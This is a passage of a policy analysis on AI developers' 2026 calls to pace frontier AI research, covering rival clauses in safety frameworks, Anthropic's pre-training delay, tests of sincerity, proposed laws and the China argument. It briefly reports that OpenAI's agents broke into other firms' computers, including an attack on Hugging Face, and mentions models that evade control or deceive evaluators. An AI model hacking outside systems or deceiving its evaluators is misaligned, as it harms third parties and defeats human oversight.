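The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked for even less. It called for "the option to buy time" and did not ask any company to slow down. Its signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagreed about what they wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google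 thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Signing the letter was probably harder for some employees than for others. Anthropic's staff were agreeing with their chief executive, while Meta's were asking for preparations that Zuckerberg later implied the industry didn't need. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about the pace of AI is widespread inside the companies, but little evidence of what any company would do.

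### Clauses about rivals in company policies

Developers also mention rivals in their safety policies, usually to explain when they may relax their own rules. Under an "if others do" clause, a developer holds back only once its rivals do too. Under an "unless others do" clause, it holds back from the start but may stop if a rival is less careful.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in case a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind noted that its adoption of some measures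 might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Meta's February 2025 framework had a similar effect, but less directly. Its most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the catastrophe.

An "unless" clause is usually the stronger commitment, because a company that wants to relax its safeguards has to point to something a rival has done. OpenAI's duty to announce the change also constrains it a little. But each company judges its rivals for itself. If one developer weakens its safeguards, a second may cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third may then cite both.

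On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with a weaker one. Its first policy, published in September 2023, had required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever other companies did. Under the new policy, according to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American companies are so close together that this condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time.

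Yet nine months later Anthropic delayed pre-training because its security and alignment were not good enough, which is close to what the old policy had required. Judging the company by its February revision alone would have led to the wrong prediction. But the delay was voluntary, so Anthropic could choose not to delay next time. It gave up the firm promise before it had to decide about a much stronger model.

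### Five tests

The theory suggests five questions to ask about any call for slowing:

1. What did it cost, and would a company that only wanted to look careful have paid that?
2. Can outsiders see whether the company did it?
3. Can the company reverse it without anyone noticing?
4. Do its lobbying and spending agree with it?
5. Does it name the condition under which the company will act?

The first question is about losses the company has already taken and can't recover, and the next two are about whether it has made it hard for itself to back out. The fourth is about whether what the company tells the public matches what it does when fewer people are watching. The last matters because nobody can show that a company broke a promise if the promise doesn't say what would trigger it.

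A company can fail some of these tests and still be sincere. Security work is often secret for good reasons, and an honest executive may not know what level of danger should stop development. But rivals who plan to rely on a promise need more than honesty, since a sincere company can later change its mind or replace its chief executive.

### Anthropic's delay as a test case

Anthropic gave something up by delaying for six weeks. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley argued that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, along with moving researchers to safety work and improving the security of the model's weights. The company's defenders can also point to the months it held back Mythos. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points.

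An earlier delay is useful evidence because Anthropic did not announce it publicly. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. He was about to close a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own releases. He postponed the launch for nearly a week of tests, which found the model less dangerous than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Amodei called the decision painful. The delay was short, but publicity is an unlikely motive for it unless the company expected to tell journalists later.

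Anthropic's sincerity is harder to judge because it may also profit from delays. Before the company's stock-market listing, the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added around $200 billion to the value of a company worth about $1.3 trillion. Purchases by index funds may explain much of the gain, but if even a tenth of it was due to the delay, a company that didn't care about safety might have delayed too.

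Anthropic also benefits from looking responsible because it helps the company hire. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This could spread good practices, as he intends. thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

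Outsiders can most easily confirm that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its October prospectus. Tech Trenches found the disclosure among the risk factors, the section where a company tells investors what could go wrong. In the same section, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

Anthropic's delay is more believable because the company disclosed it as a risk before its listing, though Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same delay as leadership afterwards. Under US law, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81 billion, so inventing the delay would have been a reckless way to gain goodwill. Exaggerating its cost would also have alarmed investors,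 while playing it down would have invited criticism from safety campaigners.

The prospectus supports only part of Amodei's account. As Tech Trenches quotes it, the prospectus gave security as the reason for the delay, while his essay five weeks later added alignment. The prospectus also can't show that pre-training would otherwise have started in November, or that the company used the time well. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, and no public evidence rules this out.

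Critics also find the timing suspicious. On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, as Fortune (2026) reported, and three days later it published its call for a possible pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also points out this timing. Amodei's September essay came 10 days before a model launch, and his November essay came 11 days after the listing.

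Such coincidences are weaker evidence than they look. Between June and November, Anthropic had at least five launches or financing events, or about one every 37 days. If these had been evenly spaced, a statement published on a random day would have had about a 60% chance of falling within 11 days of one, and three such statements would all have done so about one time in five. The dates are consistent with careful timing, but also with a busy company that publishes a lot.

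Anthropic could also quietly reverse its delay, since outsiders would not see the run start early. Another commenter expects that an employee would expose the company if the delay were a cover for racing. That is plausible, because Anthropic has told both its staff and the public that the delay matters. METR's embedded evaluators might also notice an early start, though Anthropic has not published an arrangement for them to confirm the start date.

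Anthropic's lobbying is mixed evidence of its sincerity. Amodei wrote in June that the company had supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that it was now time for binding rules. But a draft bill that leaked in October was milder than the law he proposed in November. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had earlier criticised him for asking for transparency first and stricter rules later, while warning that powerful AI might be only a year or two away. His requests have since come closer to matching his warnings, which counts in his favour.

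On the last test, Anthropic has named a minimum delay and a date for review, but not the standard its security must meet. Overall, the evidence suggests the delay was real and the company was worried about theft of its weights. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a pause long enough to lose its competitive position.

### The other developers

The table applies the same tests to all five companies. "None known" means no public evidence has emerged, possibly in part because the company discloses little.

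| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Six weeks of pre-training, staff moved to safety, Mythos held back | Training pauses, engineering projects stopped, perplexity data published | None known | None known | A delayed launch |
| Visible to outsiders | Partly, through the prospectus | Partly, through its own reports and evaluators | No slowdown to check | No slowdown to check | Only through its own account |
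| Quietly reversible | Probably | Yes, as in October | No commitment to reverse | No commitment to reverse | No continuing commitment known |
| Lobbying and spending | Mixed | Mixed | High spending, endorsed slowing | Little evidence | High spending, didn't endorse slowing |
| Condition named | Rivals pause verifiably; no test for ending its own delay | An example in its charter; no threshold since | Everyone else pauses | None | None |

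OpenAI disrupted its own work at least as much as Anthropic did. Besides pausing training, it stopped 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive, Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. But these pauses mostly followed security failures. A company whose agents had broken into other firms' computers would probably have stopped to make repairs whatever it thought about the pace of AI. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI takes such incidents seriously, but they are weaker evidence that it would slow down without one. Its publication of its perplexity scores is better evidence of that, because no incident forced it to share sensitive data with competitors.

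Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing on 12 September, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety. The delay could be expensive for shareholders who want to sell. It also leaves outsiders without an OpenAI prospectus, and Anthropic's prospectus was their best evidence about that company. When OpenAI resumed training in October, it said nothing about it for three weeks, which showed that a private company can change course without telling the public.

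OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that the company will stop competing with a careful rival, typically if that rival has a better-than-even chance of reaching human-level AI within two years. This condition is more specific than anything in OpenAI's 2026 statements. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met it, and it has never announced that one has.

Google's record consists almost entirely of statements. Hassabis stated a clear condition in January, and his September endorsement was consistent with it. But TheWrap reports that in July Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned investment for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, largely for AI infrastructure. This doesn't prove that Hassabis was insincere, because the decision came before the endorsement, data centres also serve existing customers, and he doesn't set Alphabet's budget. A better test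 will be whether Alphabet changes its plans for 2027.

Musk's endorsement is the hardest to judge. Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, so "Dario is right" surprised people in the field. But he gave up nothing by saying it, and it didn't commit xAI to anything. He had also signed the 2023 letter while setting up a company to compete with the laboratories it addressed. He may have believed that AI was too dangerous to leave to others, but rivals in 2026 had reason to wait for xAI to act.

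Meta looks consistent partly because it promised little. In July it raised the lower end of its planned investment, making the range $130 billion to $145 billion, and it did not respond when TheWrap asked about Amodei's proposal. Days later, Zuckerberg cited the delayed launch of Meta's Muse model as evidence that the company already acts on safety concerns. Rivals can at least take his position at face value and plan for Meta to keep competing.

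### How a sincere pledge can never take effect

A developer can honestly prefer a joint pause and still never take part in one. In Dearnaley's example, which uses rough numbers, a company believes AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company gets there first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If it has a one-in-four chance of being first, racing gives a 65% chance of a good outcome and stopping alone gives 60%. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 85%, the company would sincerely want one but keep racing until the others agreed.

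Every developer can reason this way. If four companies each believed they were the most careful, at least three would be wrong. Felstead makes the same point about laboratories that each conclude they should keep going.

Anthropic's June condition is also hard to meet because it depends on several developers in more than one country. If four rivals each had a 70% chance of meeting the condition, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would meet it is only 24%. An insincere company risks less by promising to act on a condition that is unlikely to be met, so the pledge is weaker evidence of sincerity, even if Anthropic is sincere.

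A pledge can also depend on a change of mind that outsiders can't observe. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of why he believes it can be, or how he would find out he was wrong. Dearnaley recalls that Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15–25%. If so, a risk that high hasn't led Amodei to stop, and he hasn't said what level would. He could make the promise testable by listing the findings that would change his mind, such as evidence that a model had deceived its evaluators and that repeated attempts to correct it had failed.

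Outsiders can still look at whether a company is trying to bring about the condition it set for slowing. Anthropic said in June that it would spend the following months discussing coordination with policymakers and other developers, and it has since let in evaluators who could help verify a pause. OpenAI has published a measure that rivals might share. Lifland and his colleagues call for a much greater sacrifice. They propose pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resuming only if negotiations fail.

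It would also help if Amodei said, as thezvi wants him to, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If he said yes, he could no longer cite China as a reason to reject a pause that China had joined. If he said no, rivals would know that matching Anthropic's restraint would never lead to a full stop. Amodei rejects a pause in his November essay without answering the question.

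## Asking governments to bind every competitor

A company that would slow down only if its rivals did can ask the government to slow them all. Lawfare quotes Amodei calling for some "actions taken by governments that bind everyone". A law reaches developers that would never sign a joint pledge, and it removes the antitrust problem. But a law can also favour the companies that ask for it, and they may promote something different in Congress from what they request in public.

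### What a law adds

In the earlier example with four developers, each could gain 2 by racing while the other three paused. If the law imposes an expected penalty greater than 2, a developer would lose by racing. The law doesn't need developers to sign it, so none of them can hold out for a concession. Amodei argues that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

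The penalty has to be large enough, though. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it included fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year would cost up to $365 million, which is 73% of revenue for a company at the threshold but less than 1% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The larger company might prefer to pay the fine and keep its lead. A fine set as a share of revenue, or a court order to stop, would deter the largest developers better.

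### Why a company may profit from its own regulation

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a rule adds $3 per unit to a large company's costs and $10 per unit to its smaller rivals' costs, and the rivals' costs set the market price. The price rises by $10, so the large company earns $7 more on each unit it still sells, without having to sell at a loss to drive anyone out.

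Safety paperwork can work this way because much of its cost is fixed. If tests, audits and reports cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Speed limits are different because a waiting period most hurts the developer whose new model would help its research most, and a capability threshold stops the leader first. The theory therefore gives more reason to suspect a leading company that asks for audits than one that asks for a limit on its own pace.

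The same year, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described a common political alliance as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because shops couldn't compete with them on Sundays. Politicians could quote the Baptists while helping both. Such an alliance is a reason to read a law's details, since those are what the bootleggers care about most, but it doesn't prove that the law is bad.

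### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but it resisted regulation for the next decade and largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s.

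In September 1986, DuPont and an industry group it belonged to came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC use by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont was still telling US senators that the evidence didn't justify deeper cuts. Within three weeks, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

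DuPont had commercial reasons to want a worldwide rule that bound its competitors. CFCs were cheap and earned thin profits. Substitutes would cost several times as much, so few customers would switch while CFCs remained legal. DuPont could also afford more research than most competitors. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the profits it expected from substitutes explain its strategy. The historian Edward Parson puts more weight on its fear that the United States would regulate alone and leave European producers free to keep making CFCs.

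The public benefited regardless of DuPont's motives. Governments later tightened the protocol into a full phase-out, and United Nations scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. But ozone was an easier case than AI because governments could count tonnes of gas, scientists outside the industry supplied the evidence, and substitutes let customers keep their refrigerators. AI developers supply much of the evidence about their own models, and nobody has a safe substitute that does everything a more capable model would do.

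### From licences to a speed limit

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain capability level and be able to revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring prior approval, as its chairman said Europe did, would be "disastrous". On 9 September 2026, OpenAI again called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

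Anthropic's requests became stricter more steadily. In 2025 it supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices, arguing that nobody yet understood the risks well enough to write more precise rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could then block deployment of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

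The proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Even so, Amodei left tougher measures for later, writing that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves", and then asked for them less than six months afterwards. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, in between, Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up its research enough to pass the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

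In his essay of 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law on frontier developers, which Mynavi News summarises in detail:

1. Developers assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party that it licenses, tests and audits models. The authorities can stop a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to society.
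3. Every company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The authorities can block training or deployment when a model reaches a set level of capability without meeting the matching safety standard.

The first three principles mostly produce information, and the last two slow development directly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the first three but doubts they would constrain an unwilling company. He expects that xAI or Meta could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. The law would therefore have to specify who judges a report and what happens if it is inadequate.

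Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the new rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite.

### What Anthropic promoted in Congress

Six weeks earlier, Politico had obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to a few congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask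 a federal judge for the order, and no other federal agency could stop a model.

| | June proposal | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | Deployment | Release or use, if the danger is imminent | Release, internal use and training |
| Who would decide | The government, after an outside assessment | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A government authority, under clear procedures |
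| Wait before a model improves its successors | No | No | Yes |
| State safety laws | Narrow federal override | Override on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |

The requirement of imminent danger would make this bill almost useless for pacing. A pause would have to stop a training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months, but such a run is not an imminent threat to 50 people. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident disclosed by leading developers had caused damage or deaths on that scale, so OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met the test by its results alone.

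Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI initially called the draft "pretty reasonable". But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in the summer, because that bill gave regulators more power to write rules and a stronger emergency shutdown power. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Bullock's innocent explanation for the difference, that a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse those powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

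Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to turn into legal language. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* also quotes him as promising to give states a clearer role. The November essay is consistent with that promise but isn't binding.

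Bullock, who had lost patience by then, wrote in a post reproduced by Common Dreams that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things in the essay. He is right about federal safety bills, but Anthropic has also supported state laws. In 2025 it was the first major AI developer to endorse California's SB 53, while trade groups attacked the bill, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. Bullock proposes a fair test in which someone writes the strong bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

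### Four designs for a national limit

The most detailed plan for such a law is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs. The plan describes four options and assumes that the federal government enforces them.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which developers must use all their computing power to serve customers. They could still earn revenue, but would have no computing power left for training. The second option is less strict and might, for example, require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

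Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project would make developers publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then pay the full cost, while every competitor could also benefit. A developer could also cheat by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, so the law would have to ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' records.

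A third option is a much stricter waiting period, under which companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. The public would then often have a model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

The fourth option limits risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the law might cap it at 1% a month. This rewards a developer for choosing a safer method and doesn't slow work that is already safe. But if three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

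1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%

The AI Futures Project admits that the threshold is "enormously high" and proposes it only because in its example the risk without a limit is 75%. Nobody can measure such risks to within a percentage point, so companies would press the assessors for lower numbers. A government could also press for higher numbers to punish a company it disliked. A cap on computing power is cruder, but it treats all developers alike and makes favouritism easier to see. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes that a strong argument for starting with computing power.

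### What existing law allows

The AI Futures Project believes the government could require pacing now, with little preparation, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress. A reader's comment under the project's paper disputes this. No existing statute mentions training runs or capability limits, so the President would probably have to rely on one of two older laws.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict transactions in response to a foreign threat. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it doesn't authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would also be sceptical of using it to control domestic research. The Defense Production Act lets the President direct materials and services towards national defence. Governments have used it to increase production, and the commenter doubts that they could use it to make data centres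 do less. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs, which is a much weaker requirement than stopping them. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The government has already delayed models without a new law, including through export controls. Those controls cover technology that reaches foreigners, so they are better suited to restricting a model's release than to restricting training by a company's own staff in an American data centre.

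New legislation could take years. The commenter estimates four to six, including one or two for an agency to write detailed rules. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to automate programming fully between 2027 and 2030. Another reader points out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks. Congress could also save time by writing a simple limit, such as a waiting period, into the statute instead of leaving it to an agency.

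### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked plans to test models before release, calling them a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article favourable to Sacks, quotes him as warning that approvals could take years, as they do for new drugs and aircraft. The article adds that expensive regulation could keep new companies out.

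Supporters of regulation reply that their rules exempt small companies. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. A start-up that hopes to challenge Anthropic also has to cross the threshold eventually, and would then face the full cost of compliance while its revenue was still small. Lawmakers could phase in the duties to avoid imposing that cost all at once.

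Sacks's theory also doesn't easily explain why industry groups fought SB 53, which required little more than disclosure. If safety rules clearly protected large companies, their trade associations should have welcomed the bill. His complaint about delay is harder to answer, because a slowdown law is supposed to cause delay. Such a law could at least set a deadline for each review, so that a model didn't wait merely because an agency was short of staff.

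Developers of open models have a separate objection. Once they publish a model's weights, they can't withdraw it, monitor its users or prevent others from modifying it. A law that required them to do these things would in effect ban open release, which is what Meta and others feared from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But testing before release is also more important for open models, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. A law could avoid banning open release by applying the same capability test to open and closed models without making developers responsible for every later copy.

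The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam worries more about officials. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the regulator that could switch it off. Requiring a judge's approval, as in Anthropic's October draft, is one answer, though the judge would need to act before a dangerous training run finished.

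Capture can also make rules too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that under Amodei's plan companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. After Amodei's November essay, Casar wrote that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

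The bill addresses a weakness in Amodei's plan. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, and that its waiting periods were too short. A pause that lasts until Congress acts also gives companies a reason to support a law quickly, because they have more to lose from years of debate if they can't keep training.

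But a permanent ban needs a definition that courts can apply. AI already surpasses people at some intellectual tasks, so a ban based on any single ability would prohibit existing models, while a ban covering only AI that surpasses people at everything might take effect too late. Amodei himself objects that AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states might build it first.

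### Congress and the White House after the elections

Democrats' sweeping victories in the November 2026 midterm elections made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The party takes control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill still needs President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto. Most contested bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump has called the demands for a slowdown "negative forces" and relies mainly on voluntary pledges.

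The main bargaining point is pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Technology companies want one national standard. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also argues for one, calling a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating. Most Democrats resist weakening the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the division is not purely partisan. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who objects to a three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

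The wording of a pre-emption clause could decide whether any American government can order a slowdown. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft lets states regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it, so states could not order a pause in development. If Congress passed such a clause in exchange for only disclosure and audit requirements, it would stop states from imposing a binding limit without creating a federal power to impose one.

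### The argument about China

A US law can stop Chinese developers from selling in America, but not from training models in China. Sacks predicts that "China's gonna win" if models have to queue for approval, and Trump has also used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

How long the United States could slow down depends on its lead and on how fast China moves without it. Let the lead be L months of work at full speed, and let s and c be the American and Chinese speeds as shares of full speed. If China is faster, the lead lasts

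L / (c − s) months

If American companies had an eight-month lead and slowed to half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would disappear after 16 months. If Chinese companies also slowed, to three quarters of full speed, it would last 32 months.

The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American work stopped. By the formula, this implies that China would advance at only a third to two thirds of full speed on its own. That speed estimate comes from a group that favours slowing, and it would be too low if Chinese researchers are more inventive than the group assumes. But American companies could speed up again if China came close, and a slowdown could lengthen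 their lead if they used the time to protect their models from theft.

Amodei wants to protect the lead directly. He and OpenAI support three bills that would track exported AI chips more closely, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips there for 18 months. In early December, lawmakers were negotiating to add them to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. These bills would hinder Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chinese rivals without slowing either company, so their support is much weaker evidence of restraint than support for a limit on their own training would be.

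## Why no joint slowdown had formed by December 2026

Company leaders and their critics blame the lack of a joint slowdown on fear of losing to China, but also on antitrust law, investors, the White House and the difficulty of checking on rivals. Each explanation predicts slightly different behaviour, so the agreements developers have and haven't made since 2023 help to distinguish between them.

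### What developers had agreed to

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to write shared safety rules in the meantime. It said the pause should be verifiable but didn't explain who would verify it or how to measure a model's power. No laboratory agreed to the terms. That April, Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so the company may have been doing part of what the letter called for without promising to.

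The next attempt did include a promise to stop. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company set its own level, judged its own models and faced no penalty for breaking its promise. The commitments also didn't require the other companies to stop if one did.

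In August 2026 Senator Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to act on conditional promises to slow down. His letter, which thezvi reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes OpenAI's 2025 pledge to "halt further development" if a model reached a critical level before strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI had begun to treat Astra as a possible critical model only days earlier. It locked the model down and tightened its controls, but thezvi notes that it had no interest in an extended pause. OpenAI could argue that it had done all it promised, because the pledge allowed work to continue under strong safeguards. Its rivals had made no promise about what they would do if OpenAI's model crossed OpenAI's threshold.

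The safety collaboration between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which became public in September 2026, doesn't appear to cover the pace of development either. Chris Lehane of OpenAI compared the collaboration to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The comparison fits because airlines share what they learn from accidents but don't agree to limit how much they fly.

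President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, in Hindustan Times, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord's title is misleading because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain, the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

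The Accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

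The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text states only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

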